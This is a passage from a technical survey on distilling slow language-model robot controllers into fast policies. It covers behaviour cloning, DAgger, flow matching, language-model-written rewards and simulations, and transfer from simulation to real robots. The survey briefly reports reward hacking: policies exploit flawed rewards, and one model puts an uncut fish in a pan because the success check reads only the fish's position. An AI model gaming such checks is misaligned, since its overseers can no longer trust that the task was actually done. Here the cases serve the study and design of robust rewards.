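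Perception failures are the hardest to notice, because a program checks only what its author thought of. Jiang and colleagues' towel program found the cloth by its dark-blue colour, so the agent had to rewrite that part before the robot could fold a light-blue one. In Sun and colleagues' tool task, 24 of the last 26 failures passed all of the program's own checks. The quality of the measurements matters as much. One version of the tool program succeeded in 41 of 47 episodes with accurate depth data, and another version succeeded in 2 of 32 with poorer depth data.

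A frozen program can't reason about situations its checks don't cover, so X-Harness calls the language model when a program gets stuck. A developer can also repair the code and freeze it again, but each repair fixes a smaller share of the remaining failures, especially on long tasks and tasks that need precise contact. For such cases, Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent should learn to recognise when to stop editing code and train a small policy for the stage that keeps failing.

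## Training a policy on the slow model's successful runs

A program works well when its author can say what the robot should do and how to measure it. Keeping a brush in contact with a block, or guiding a cloth as it folds, is hard to code but easy to demonstrate, and a policy can learn it from recordings. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy recorded actions. The recordings usually come from people who steer the robot by remote control, but a slow model that can already finish the task can also supply them. Researchers then call the slow model the teacher, the fast policy the student, and the training distillation.

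### From a run to a training example

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Let the slow model do the task many times from varied starting positions, with the simulator paused or the scene still while it thinks.
2. Record the camera images, joint positions and commands.
3. Check each outcome by measuring the scene, without relying on the model's own report, and keep the successes.
4. Cut out the time the arm spent waiting for the model.
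5. Resample the rest to the student's control rate.
6. Train the student to predict the next commands from the images.
7. Test the student alone, with the clock running.

Skipping step 4 can ruin the training set. Suppose a run takes 12 decisions, each with 32 seconds of thinking and 2 seconds of motion. A camera running at 25 Hz saves 10,200 frames, and the arm stands still in 9,600 of them. The last image before a movement looks the same as one taken 30 seconds earlier, so the student can't tell when to start and mostly learns to stay still. A simulator that stops during model calls avoids these frames, but programs written by a model can still produce others when they pause to measure or to let the arm settle.

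*Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for removing pauses. The rule keeps a frame if, since the previous frame, the gripper has moved more than 1 mm along any axis or turned more than 3 milliradians (about 0.17 degrees) about any axis, a finger has moved more than 0.1 mm, or the gripper command has changed. It also keeps the first and last frames. The conditions on the fingers and the gripper command preserve the moment of grasping, when the arm is still.

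The rule can delete slow movements. At 25 Hz, 1 mm per frame is 2.5 cm per second, so it would remove the frames in which the robot lowers a plug more slowly than that. Comparing each frame with the last one kept would avoid this. The rule can also delete waits that are part of the task, such as waiting for a light to come on. The log records when the model was thinking, so an engineer can cut only those intervals.

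Resampling is needed because the slow model's targets lie seconds apart, and the training set should contain the movement between them, at the rate the student will run. If the log has position p₁ at time t₁ and p₂ at time t₂, the position at a time t between them is

position(t) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (t − t₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

For a student that runs at 25 Hz, the engineer computes this every 40 milliseconds and pairs each camera image with the positions that followed it. The teacher never received most of these images, only those taken between movements. They are still valid training examples if nothing in the scene moved by itself in the meantime.

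The engineer can also speed up the movement. Playing a path twice as fast quadruples the accelerations, and therefore the forces that make a held cup slip or spill. The safest parts to speed up are those where the gripper is empty and far from anything it could hit.

### The loss

Let o be what the robot senses at one moment and A the next few commands in the recording. The simplest loss for a policy with weights θ is

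loss(θ) = average over recorded moments of ‖policy(o) − A‖²

Squared-error loss works poorly when the teacher has several good ways to do something. If the teacher passes a box on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two paths, which leads straight into the box.

Flow matching, which π0 and π0.5 use, avoids this. Training mixes the recorded chunk with random noise ε, using a proportion u between 0 and 1, and a network v learns to predict the direction from the chunk to the noise:

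X = (1 − u) × A + u × ε

loss(θ) = average of ‖v(X, u, o) − (ε − A)‖²

When the robot runs, the policy starts from pure noise and turns it into a chunk of commands in a few small steps. Depending on the starting noise, the commands can follow the left path or the right path.

The choice of loss can greatly affect a policy's success rate. *Scaling Up and Distilling Down* (Ha, Florence and Song, 2023) trained two kinds of policy to balance a toy bus on a block. A network trained on the squared error succeeded in 35.5% of attempts, and one that used diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, in 79.0%.

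### Why small errors grow

A student that copies its teacher almost perfectly can still fail. Suppose it chooses wrongly once in a thousand steps, in situations like those in the recordings. A 20-second task at 25 Hz has 500 steps. After the first mistake, the gripper may be somewhere that no recording covers, and every later step may go wrong too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express this as a bound:

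student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + T² × ε

Here T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the teacher's situations, and a wrong step costs at most 1. T is squared because the policy can make its first mistake at any step, and that mistake can spoil the steps after it. In the example, the extra cost could reach 250 of the 500 steps. Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the cost does grow this fast.

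The bound is lower if the student's error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches itself:

student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If the teacher needs 10 steps to get back on course, the extra cost in the example falls to 5 steps. If the student drops a glass, the teacher can't undo the mistake, so u may be as large as T, in which case the advantage disappears.

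DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for training on those situations. It starts with ordinary cloning. The student then runs by itself, the teacher states what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student trains again on all the data so far. After several rounds, the engineer keeps the version that does best in validation. In the original experiments, a person provided the actions for a racing game and a planning program provided them for *Super Mario Bros.*

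At GPT-6 Astra's typical 32 seconds per move, labelling all 500 steps of one 20-second run would take about 4.4 hours, and labelling 100 runs would take more than 18 days. Asking the model only once per second of motion cuts the total for 100 runs to about 18 hours, but the engineer must then convert each answer from a target into a second of commands. The scene must also stay exactly as the student left it until the answer arrives, so the method won't work on a real robot if, for example, a ball has started to roll.

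Corrections are easier to get when the right answer is simple to define wherever the robot ends up. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) trained a navigation model with 2 billion parameters to predict the direction of the route relative to the robot's heading. That direction is defined whichever way the robot faces, so the researchers could relabel the positions that the policy itself reached, which raised its success rate.

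Teng and colleagues had the slow model write a program that makes the corrections, so the model didn't have to answer at every step. After π0 fails, a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol finds the frame where the failure began, and the system restores the simulator to that point. The agent then writes and tests a program that finishes the task from there. The same program can correct similar failures without the agent having to reason at length again.

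| Benchmark | π0 before | Trained further on its own successes | Trained further on repaired failures and successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | not possible | 30.0% |

Training a policy on its own successes mostly teaches it what it can already do, and there were no successes to learn from on the RoboCasa tasks. Repairing failed runs is harder on a real robot, because someone has to reset the scene and replay the failed run up to the chosen frame before testing each repair.

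The programs' successful runs were useless as training data until Teng and colleagues processed them. They measured this on LIBERO by adding one processing step at a time.

| Training data | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Programs' runs as recorded | 0% |
| With noise added to the arm's commands | 81% |
| With pauses removed as well | 89% |
| With poorly matching runs dropped as well | 95% |

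The researchers think the raw runs failed because they were too smooth and too similar, so they contained almost no examples of an arm that was slightly off course. To create some, the researchers pushed the arm a little at each step:

push now = 0.85 × previous push + 0.53 × new random push

Each push resembles the one before, so the arm drifts to one side for several steps, as it would after a real error, and the program has to steer it back. Before any training, the final step computes π0's flow-matching loss on each recording and drops those whose motions π0 predicts unusually badly. This removed 10 of 120 runs and still raised the success rate.

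Predicting chunks of commands also limits how errors grow. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that if small disturbances in the robot's motion die out on their own, a sufficiently long chunk keeps the error limited however long the task is. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that the distance from the teacher's path can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that chunks reduce this growth. It also shows that a policy that decides again at every step, using an older observation, does just as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from predicting actions from past observations, rather than from making fewer decisions, as people often say.

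### An early example and its successors

Ha and colleagues carried out most of the procedure in 2023, with a far weaker language model. GPT-3 split each task into subtasks and chose which object to handle. Ordinary planning software then sampled grasps and paths at random in a simulator. GPT-3 also wrote a short function to test whether each subtask had worked, for example by reading the angle of a mailbox flag. If a subtask failed, the robot tried again from wherever it was, with a different random grasp. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on the runs that passed, and it ran at about 35 Hz on an RTX 3080 graphics card.

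| Task family | Data collector | Student | Student trained without retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a toy bus | 45.0% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Launch a block with a catapult | 7.3% | 58.3% | 38.5% |
| Move objects to a bin | 82.0% | 80.0% | 32.5% |
| Send a package by mailbox | 3.0% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| Put objects in a drawer | 31.8% | 55.8% | 22.7% |
| Average | 33.8% | 67.0% | 32.2% |

The trained policy succeeded twice as often as the system that generated its training data, probably because it learned only from successful attempts. Retries were just as important. Without them, the training data contained no missed grasps followed by better ones, and the policy's average success rate fell by more than half. In 50 real-world trials of moving five unfamiliar objects, a policy trained on simulated images with varied appearance succeeded 76% of the time.

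The method relied on the simulator. The success tests read true object positions and contacts, which a real robot doesn't have access to. At a success rate of 3%, collecting 500 good mailbox runs would also take about 17,000 attempts, which is impractical on a real arm.

Newer models are much stronger teachers. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that controlled two robot arms in two tasks: removing the lid of a gift box, and opening the box to move a named block to a tray. The programs, which could read the objects' true positions, succeeded in 96.7% of 2,048 varied scenes. The researchers trained π0.5 on 1,000 of the successful runs, giving it only camera images and the robot's joint readings. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, matching Opus 5.5's rate when it controlled the robot step by step. The policy took about two minutes per task, compared with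 about 29 minutes for Opus 5.5.

These tests all used the same simulated box, but the policy also succeeded in 55% of attempts with positions, appearances and physics that were not in its training data. Qin and colleagues describe a much larger collection, RoboUniverse-10K, with about 17,000 recorded runs of GPT-6 Astra on training tasks.

### Demonstrations by GPT-6 Astra on a real arm

In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) let Astra record demonstrations on a real SO-101 robot arm, which has five joints and a gripper. The four tasks were operating a claw machine, stacking cups, folding a cloth and closing a lid. Nobody intervened during a run, but Astra's prompt included five human demonstrations of each task.

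With those examples alone, Astra stacked the cups in 8 of 10 trials and closed the lid in 2 of 10. After the researchers added 8 to 16 short recordings per task that showed how to correct a misplaced gripper, Astra stacked the cups in all 10 trials and closed the lid in 5.

Recording was slow because runs could take tens of minutes, and some took more than 100. At half an hour each, the 80 successful runs the researchers used would occupy the arm for 40 hours, not counting failures. Astra became faster as it gathered successful examples in its context. On the lid task, time and cost both fell by more than half between the first and second successes. On the cups, the cost fell from about $18 to $7 between the second and third. These figures leave out failed attempts and preparation, so a usable demonstration costs more, especially for the lid, where half of the trials failed.

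The researchers then trained π0.5 on 20 human and 20 generated demonstrations per task. For comparison, they trained another copy on 40 human demonstrations. They ran each policy 20 times per task without Astra's help.

| Task | 40 human demonstrations | 20 human and 20 generated |
|---|---|---|
| Operate a claw machine | 90% | 90% |
| Stack cups | 55% | 60% |
| Fold a cloth | 50% | 40% |
| Close a lid | 10% | 15% |
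| All four | 41 of 80 | 41 of 80 |

With 80 trials on each side, the true difference could be as large as about 15 percentage points in either direction, despite the tie. Kim and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the 20 human demonstrations alone, so the generated half of the data may have added a lot or almost nothing. They say they are collecting more runs to test policies trained entirely on generated data.

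For a fifth task, placing lettered cubes on a crossword board, Astra recorded the demonstrations. The trained policy placed a cube correctly on the first try in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 13 when Astra controlled the arm directly. But the policy was faster, which more than made up for its misses in one-hour games. When Astra chose the words and the policy moved the cubes, they averaged 14.4 points, while Astra alone averaged 8.0. In one recorded pair of games, the arm moved for about nine minutes with the policy and less than three without it.

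The researchers also described each existing recording from a simulated kitchen at three levels, as a whole task, as subtasks, and as single movements such as lifting an apple, with several wordings of each. When Claude Fable 5 gave the instructions, a policy trained on all of these descriptions succeeded in 48.5% of long kitchen tasks, compared with 38.1% for one trained only on subtask descriptions.

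The real policy was also slower than planned. It sent 18.5 to 19.9 commands per second in later bench tests, below the target of 30, partly because it ran on a remote computer.

### Smaller students

A VLA can also be too slow or too large for a robot's onboard computer, and cloning can train a smaller policy to replace it. In *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation*, Shi, Zhang and Lu (2026) trained a student with 158 million parameters on the successful runs of OpenVLA, which has 7 billion. The student runs at 12.5 Hz on an RTX 4090, about 3.3 times as fast as OpenVLA.

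Their method, VLA-AD, tries to keep such a small student from drifting off course by explaining the recordings to it during training. Simple rules assign each frame to one of nine phases, such as approaching, grasping or transporting. A vision-language model then describes the frame in a few sentences that use the phase's name. If the robot is operating something, the model looks at five frames together, because a half-open drawer looks the same whether the robot is opening or closing it. The training loss has two parts:

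total loss = loss with images, instruction and description + α × loss with images and instruction only

In both parts, the student has to predict the teacher's next five actions. The second part prevents the student from relying on the descriptions, which are absent when the robot runs. Describing 81,000 frames cost about $7.

On three sets of LIBERO tasks, the student came within 0.27% of OpenVLA's success rate on average. When π0.5 was the teacher, the student did better than it on two of the three sets. Shi and colleagues also saw that OpenVLA often sent contradictory commands to open and close the gripper while the scene hardly changed. The phase labels stayed constant through these episodes, and the student's gripper commands were steadier than the teacher's. However, OpenVLA fails completely on LIBERO-PRO, so matching a teacher on LIBERO is weak evidence that a student can recover from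 a large error.

*LocalNav* (Baumann, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) distilled navigation decisions from three cloud models into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The robot builds a map of rooms and objects, and a language model decides whether to go to an object, explore a room, look for new rooms or stop. A separate fast policy drives the robot. The researchers ran each cloud model on the task in simulation, kept about 500 decisions from its successful searches, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on each set.

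| Teacher | Teacher's success | Student's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 35.2% |

The best teacher didn't produce the best student, possibly because Claude wrote about three times as much visible text per decision as Gemini, which gave Claude's student more reasoning to copy. In support of this, training on shortened versions of Claude's reasoning lowered the student's success rate to between 31.0% and 32.7%. Mixing examples from all three teachers didn't help either, giving a success rate of 30.4%.

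Reinforcement learning raised the best student's success rate to 37.4%. Like RoMA-27B, it still reasons in text before each decision, and writing that text takes most of its time on the robot's computer. A version with compressed weights, also rewarded for brevity in training, needed 42 seconds of computing per search, compared with 214 for the student trained only on Claude's examples. The compressed version succeeded in 34.5% of searches and took about 7 seconds per decision, while a call to Gemini in the cloud took almost 11.

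### What the student inherits and what it loses

A slow model often approaches an object in several short moves or goes to the wrong one first, and the student copies these detours even after the pauses are removed. Qin and colleagues used D&A to train a policy for a two-armed robot to retrieve a book. All 150 demonstrations succeeded, but 100 contained detours such as pulling at another book. D&A estimated how much each chunk of actions advanced the task and trained the policy on the 35% that advanced it most. The policy's successful runs averaged 18.8 seconds, compared with 28.5 for a policy trained on all the data.

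Cutting detours can also remove the retries that helped Ha and colleagues' student so much. An engineer can avoid this by cutting the missed grasp but keeping the second approach, which shows the student how to continue after a miss.

Errors that vary from run to run tend to average out in training, but repeated errors do not. If the teacher always grips a cup 5 mm too far to the left, the student will too. The success check may not catch this. If the fingers have 10 mm to spare, all the teacher's runs succeed, but the student has only 5 mm left for its own errors. Measuring the offset in the recordings and correcting the commands before training would remove the problem.

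Keeping only successes also changes which situations the student sees. Suppose a cup starts equally often near the arm and far from it, and the teacher succeeds in 90% of the near cases and 10% of the far ones. Then 90% of the kept runs start with a near cup, and the student gets the least practice on the harder far cases. Recording until each kind of start has enough successes corrects this, although the far cases will need nine times as many attempts as the near ones. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* spread its 1,000 runs evenly over eight groups of physical conditions.

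Filtering by whole runs also discards the successful parts of failed runs. Qin and colleagues mention Robo-COP, which can keep a successful pickup from an episode that later failed, after one model has checked the log and another has checked the video.

The student also does worse when the teacher relied on information the student doesn't receive. The gift-box programs read exact object positions and succeeded in nearly all scenes, while the policy that copied them from camera images succeeded in about half. Similarly, a slow model can base a choice on an image from a minute ago, but a policy that receives only the current images can't learn that choice, however many examples it gets.

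The student also cannot replan. It learned movements that worked but not the reasons for choosing them, so when a step fails in an unfamiliar way, it can only repeat the recorded movements. Kim and colleagues measured part of this loss. Their policy succeeded in 41 of 80 trials alone and in 52 when Astra watched and gave it instructions, but with Astra's help the arm had to wait between movements. On the cloth task, successful runs with Astra's guidance took 16.3 minutes on average, about half the 31.4 minutes Astra needed by itself.

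## Having the slow model write the training problem

Copying needs a successful run, which the slow model can't produce for some tasks. For example, a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance, but the slow model takes seconds to make each decision. The model can still write code that measures how well the robot is balancing, and a learning algorithm can use that measurement to find the motions by trial and error.

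In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. The reward is the function that computes the score at each step from the state of the robot and the objects around it. Training tries to maximise the total:

total reward = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for less.

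The slow model writes the reward and sometimes also specifies what the policy observes, which commands it can send, when an attempt ends and what the simulated world contains. After training, the robot no longer needs the slow model and runs the policy, which can be a very small network. Berman and colleagues capped theirs at 200,000 parameters, while OpenVLA has 7 billion.

### Eureka's loop

The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A policy that starts with random movements may never succeed, though, and then every attempt scores the same and there is nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore write rewards that also give credit for partial progress, and they usually find the right mix by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed this work to GPT-4:

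1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a separate policy on each reward in a fast simulator.
3. It grades every policy with a fixed task score that GPT-4 doesn't write.
4. For the best reward, it lists how the task score and each part of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads this list and writes 16 new versions of that reward.

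The researchers ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 training runs, for a total of 400 runs per task. Across 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. When GPT-4 received only the task score, without the values of the reward's parts, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

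The list of values helps because it shows which part of a reward isn't working. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first version of the reward added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand scored more by keeping its fingers away. A later version replaced this with a term that grows as the fingertips approach.

### What newer systems add

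Many groups have since published variations on this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six methods with the same amount of policy training, and most differences between them were too small to be clear. Only four of 30 design choices clearly helped, and all four are simple: ranking rewards by task success, summarising the feedback, keeping the version of the policy that scored highest during training, and showing the model its last four turns. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights.

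A larger gain seems to come from showing the model what the policy does. Statistics can confirm that a drawer closed but miss that the arm hit it on the way. *RDA* (2026) therefore adds videos of the trained policy to the feedback. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) reports that on a set of humanoid tasks this raised a language model's rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction from 0.47 to 0.70.

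In *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), agents write the simulated task, the reward and the training code, with automatic checks between stages. The paper compares HARBOR's rewards with those of Eureka and REvolve, which evolves a population of rewards. All three methods used the same Claude Opus model, time budget and simulated tasks.

| Task | Eureka, simulated | REvolve, simulated | HARBOR, simulated | HARBOR, real robot |
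|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 0% | 0% | 88.5% | 50% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 0% | 36.3% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 99.7% | 93.2% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp with a many-fingered hand | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 90% |

Eureka never identified why its drawer policy failed, while the two methods that could examine the robot's behaviour found that it wasn't lifting the object high enough. On the stacking task, HARBOR also had written advice from people, which it used to build a reward in stages, each active only after the previous one was complete. The comparison doesn't show how well the model would have done without that advice. In a second run, when the model could read its notes from the first, the time needed to design the stacking reward fell from 4 hours to 30 minutes.

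A model can also write a reference motion, a rough animation of the body and limbs, and train a policy with a reward for following it. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra did this, and could change the motion, the reward or both if the policy failed. Across 19 tasks on four small robots, 57 people gave the resulting behaviour an average rating of 3.97, compared with 3.60 for policies trained with a motion that Astra couldn't revise and 2.10 for those trained with a reward alone. Most of the improvement came from having a motion to follow. Folding the legs in and then tipping over into a handstand, for example, is much easier to draw than to express as a sum of penalties.

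Agents have also begun to edit the learning algorithm. Qin and colleagues describe how an agent working on NVIDIA's GR00T 2 noticed in the logs that one component predicted future rewards badly, and replaced it. Over about 35 days, the best version the agent produced gained 10 percentage points on simulated kitchen tasks.

### Anthropic's comparison with Python controllers

Berman and colleagues tested whether a model can run the whole process by itself. Each model chose the reward, the network and the training schedule, then had 1.5 hours to train a policy for each of three simple tasks: balancing a pendulum, moving a one-legged hopper, and playing TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game in which two flippers keep a ball in the air. Nearly all the models did worse this way than when they wrote a controller in Python.

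TwinFlipper was new to all the models, and only GPT-5.4 consistently learned to play it well, although it had done relatively poorly with the other ways of controlling the game. On the pendulum and the hopper, Claude Mythos Preview came first, with GPT-5.4 close behind. Those two also trained the best policies in four-hour runs on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, but no model got the humanoid up from the floor.

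The researchers point out that training a policy involves many interdependent choices, and that each attempt takes much longer than editing a program. The limits they set probably added to the difficulty. No training run could use more than a third of the session, so there was time for only three full-length runs, and by default a model could run at most 32 copies of the simulator at once. By comparison, one Eureka search trains 80 policies. The results are good evidence that a Python controller is the better first attempt when time is short, but weaker evidence of what the same models could do with a large computing budget.

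### How a reward goes wrong

Suppose the task is to put a cup on a plate. At each step the reward gives between 0 and 1 point for how close the cup is to its place on the plate. When the cup stands there and the gripper has let go, the robot gets 10 more points and the attempt ends. This looks reasonable, but a robot that holds the cup just above the plate gets about 0.9 points at every step. With γ at 0.99, continuing to do so is worth

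0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.99² + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 90

Putting the cup down earns a bonus of only 10, so the robot learns never to let go. Raising the bonus above 90 would fix this, but rewarding the improvement in closeness since the last step is more reliable, because a hovering cup doesn't get any closer.

Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem of scale in *Text2Touch*, where they used language models to write rewards for a robot hand that turns objects. Eureka's method of adding a fixed-size bonus to the model's reward never worked here. With GPT-4o, the solve rate rose from 0% to 84% when the model could set the size of the bonus and of the penalty for dropping the object, and was given a full list of the variables it could use. With the four other models, the rate was between 10% and 31%.

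Mistakes in the reward can also survive several rounds of revision. The improved hand reward in *Eureka* includes a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5 radians a second, calculated as exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)). The penalty is 0.61 at 0.6 radians a second but only 0.007 at 1.5, so the hand can avoid nearly all of it by spinning the object much faster.

Eureka's fixed task score would expose the hovering cup, because it counts only cups on plates. But fixing the score doesn't help if the score itself is wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least three-quarters of the benchmark's own score for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place. In a care task, a policy that scored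 well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Force is hard to see on video, so the score has to measure it. Qin and colleagues recommend keeping the measurements fixed while an agent edits everything else.

An engineer can also test a reward before hours of training by applying it to recordings of successful and failed attempts and checking that the successes score higher. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) did this with recordings of people steering a real robot. Rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt ranked the success higher 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while rewards written with the help of a causal model, built beforehand from offline data, did so 96.5% of the time. Without such a test, an engineer has to train a policy on each reward to find out which ones work. In one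 round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight rewards ran without errors, but the policies they produced succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time.

### Simulations written by the model

If nobody has built a simulation of the task, the slow model can write that too. Eurekaverse, a 2024 system, had a language model write increasingly difficult terrain for a simulated four-legged robot, which learned parkour skills that also worked on the real one. According to Li, Luo and colleagues, a full run costs about $15 in model calls but takes 24 hours on eight graphics cards.

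A simulation can run without errors and still contain an impossible task. In GenSim2, another system that Li, Luo and colleagues cover, 94% of the simple generated tasks ran, but the system could solve only 78%. Copying a real scene is harder. When coding agents wrote simulators from videos, the best agent's versions reached 25.5% task success, compared with 58.8% for versions made with human help. The agent that reproduced shapes most accurately did not complete the most tasks, so a simulation that looks right may still behave wrongly.

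*Gym-Anything for Robotics* has separate agents audit each simulation over three rounds. One agent tries to break the simulation using only movements the robot could really make, and it found a real defect in about three-quarters of the 25 simulations. Success checks read the physical state directly. In a fish-filleting task, a model got no reward for putting the uncut fish in the pan, a strategy that relied on the check looking only for the fish's frame.

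### From simulation to the real robot

Reinforcement learning finds whatever works with the simulator's friction, weights and motors, which never quite match the real ones. The policy may also learn to drive the motors harder than a real robot can withstand. A walking policy from plain Eureka didn't move at all on a real four-legged robot.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) closed much of this gap with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions. The researchers first asked GPT-4 for rewards that also encourage safe, smooth movement. They then took a policy trained with those rewards, changed one physical property at a time, and recorded the lowest and highest values at which the policy still worked. Within those limits, GPT-4 chose which properties to vary and how far. For example, it kept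 bounciness low because the robot was meant to run rather than bounce. The researchers trained one policy on each of 16 such choices, and these policies walked at 1.66 metres per second on average, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed set-up. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without measured limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that they were dangerous to run.

The researchers tested all 16 policies on the robot because each had trained under different physics, which left no good way to pick the best one in simulation. Testing every policy is manageable with a small walking robot but risky with anything that could hurt somebody. Although the simulator couldn't represent a soft ball, the method also produced a policy that kept the robot balanced on a real yoga ball for an average of 15 seconds, with a loose strap in case it fell.

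Simulation can also rank policies in the wrong order, as Field and colleagues found with a robot hand. They distilled each trained policy, which knew the object's exact position, into one that uses only touch and joint readings and runs at 20 Hz. In simulation, the policies trained on model-written rewards dropped objects sooner than one trained on a human-written reward. On the real hand they held on longer, and the best of them completed 1.37 turns per attempt, compared with 0.99 for the policy with the human-written reward. The researchers think these policies' faster movements helped them react sooner to slipping, which real touch sensors register more smoothly than simulated ones.

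The choice of simulator also matters. HARBOR's policies succeeded in 50% to 90% of real trials after training in one simulator, but in only 0% to 20% after training in another, where the agents couldn't find settings that kept the robot stable. The real tests also required recordings of the robot to tune the simulator, and people to connect the policy to the hardware.

### When to choose this route

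The method suits tasks that need motion too fast for the slow model and too hard to write as a program, such as balancing, running or turning an object in the fingers. The engineer needs a simulator that gets the important physics roughly right and a measure of success that the policy can't meet without doing the task. Tasks involving food, cloth or cables are poor candidates if the simulator can't reproduce how these materials bend or tear.

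When the slow model can already complete a task, writing a program or copying the model's runs usually takes fewer resources than having it write a training problem. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) compares Eureka with a system that rewrites a controller's code after every attempt. Eureka needs many complete training runs, while the rewriting system needs only one trial per model call, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from a lot of practice.

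The price of model calls is no longer a serious obstacle. HARBOR's agents set up and trained a policy for pushing a cube in about 44 minutes for roughly $71. Without HARBOR's checks and stored advice, the same model took three hours, cost $182 and completed only 29 of 50 stages, while HARBOR completed 48. Pushing a cube is an easy task, though, and Li, Jin and colleagues warn that their system may need many rounds of repair or fail completely on new kinds of tasks.

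## Moving written reasoning into a policy's weights

A policy that copies recordings or learns from a reward usually turns camera images directly into motion. Some VLAs first write a short chain of thought before each action about what the task requires and where things are. The text helps them handle objects and instructions that their training data lacked, but writing it takes up most of the time between actions. Researchers have therefore tried to keep this benefit while having the models write less text, or none.

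### Reasoning before every action

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to write six things before each action: a restatement of the task, a plan, the current subtask, the direction of the next movement, the gripper's position in the image, and a box around each object. Object detectors and language models produced the training texts, labelling 2.5 million steps of existing recordings in seven days.

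The researchers ran 314 trials per policy on a real arm. With a familiar camera view, success rose from 44% for plain OpenVLA to 66% for the version that reasons, though both trained on the same recordings. With an unfamiliar view, it rose from 30% to 64%. A version that reasoned only about subtasks reached 48% with both views, so much of the gain came from text about positions and movements in the image.

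OpenVLA generates 7 tokens per action, and the reasoning version generates 350. Reusing earlier text recovered some of the lost speed. Keeping the plan and other high-level parts of the reasoning fixed for five steps made the policy 24% faster. Running two copies, one updating the text while the other acted, made it 40% faster. Neither change lowered the success rate, although the comparison covered only 25 trials.

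### The policy as a sum over texts

Let o be what the robot senses, a its next action and z the text it writes in between. The chance that the policy takes action a is

p(a | o) = sum over all texts z of p(a | o, z) × p(z | o)

Suppose the camera shows a full cup. The policy writes "grip the handle" 90% of the time and "grip the rim" 10% of the time. It then reaches for the handle 95% of the time if it wrote "grip the handle" and 5% of the time if it wrote "grip the rim". Overall, it reaches for the handle 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time.

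The left side of the formula contains no text, so in principle a student can learn by behaviour cloning to reach for the handle 86% of the time without writing any. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a small network can compute the right action in one pass, so this has to be tested experimentally.

The action depends directly on o as well as on z, so a network can learn to choose its action from the image and ignore its own text.

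### Writing less

RoMA-27B still reasons in words, but it writes 378 tokens per turn, compared with 3,339 for its base model, Qwen3.8-27B. On the same two chips, this cuts the time per turn from 40 seconds to 4.75.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write 5,000 simulated tasks, each with a program that checks for success. Astra then tried to solve the tasks through the same interface that the student model, RoMA-27B, would use, with the same images and commands and no access to the objects' true positions. The researchers trained RoMA-27B to reproduce the 6,835 runs that passed the checks. They also restarted some failed or disturbed runs partway through and trained on the continuations, so that the model would learn to revise a wrong estimate.

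Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 if the check passed and 0 otherwise. It raised success on LIBERO-PRO from 53.3% to 56.1% and shortened the model's replies by 14% on the episodes that both versions solved, so most of the shortening must have come from the supervised stage.

What remains of the text is mostly arithmetic. The model picks a pixel on the target, and the camera's known position and angle define a line through that pixel:

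point = camera position + distance × direction of the line

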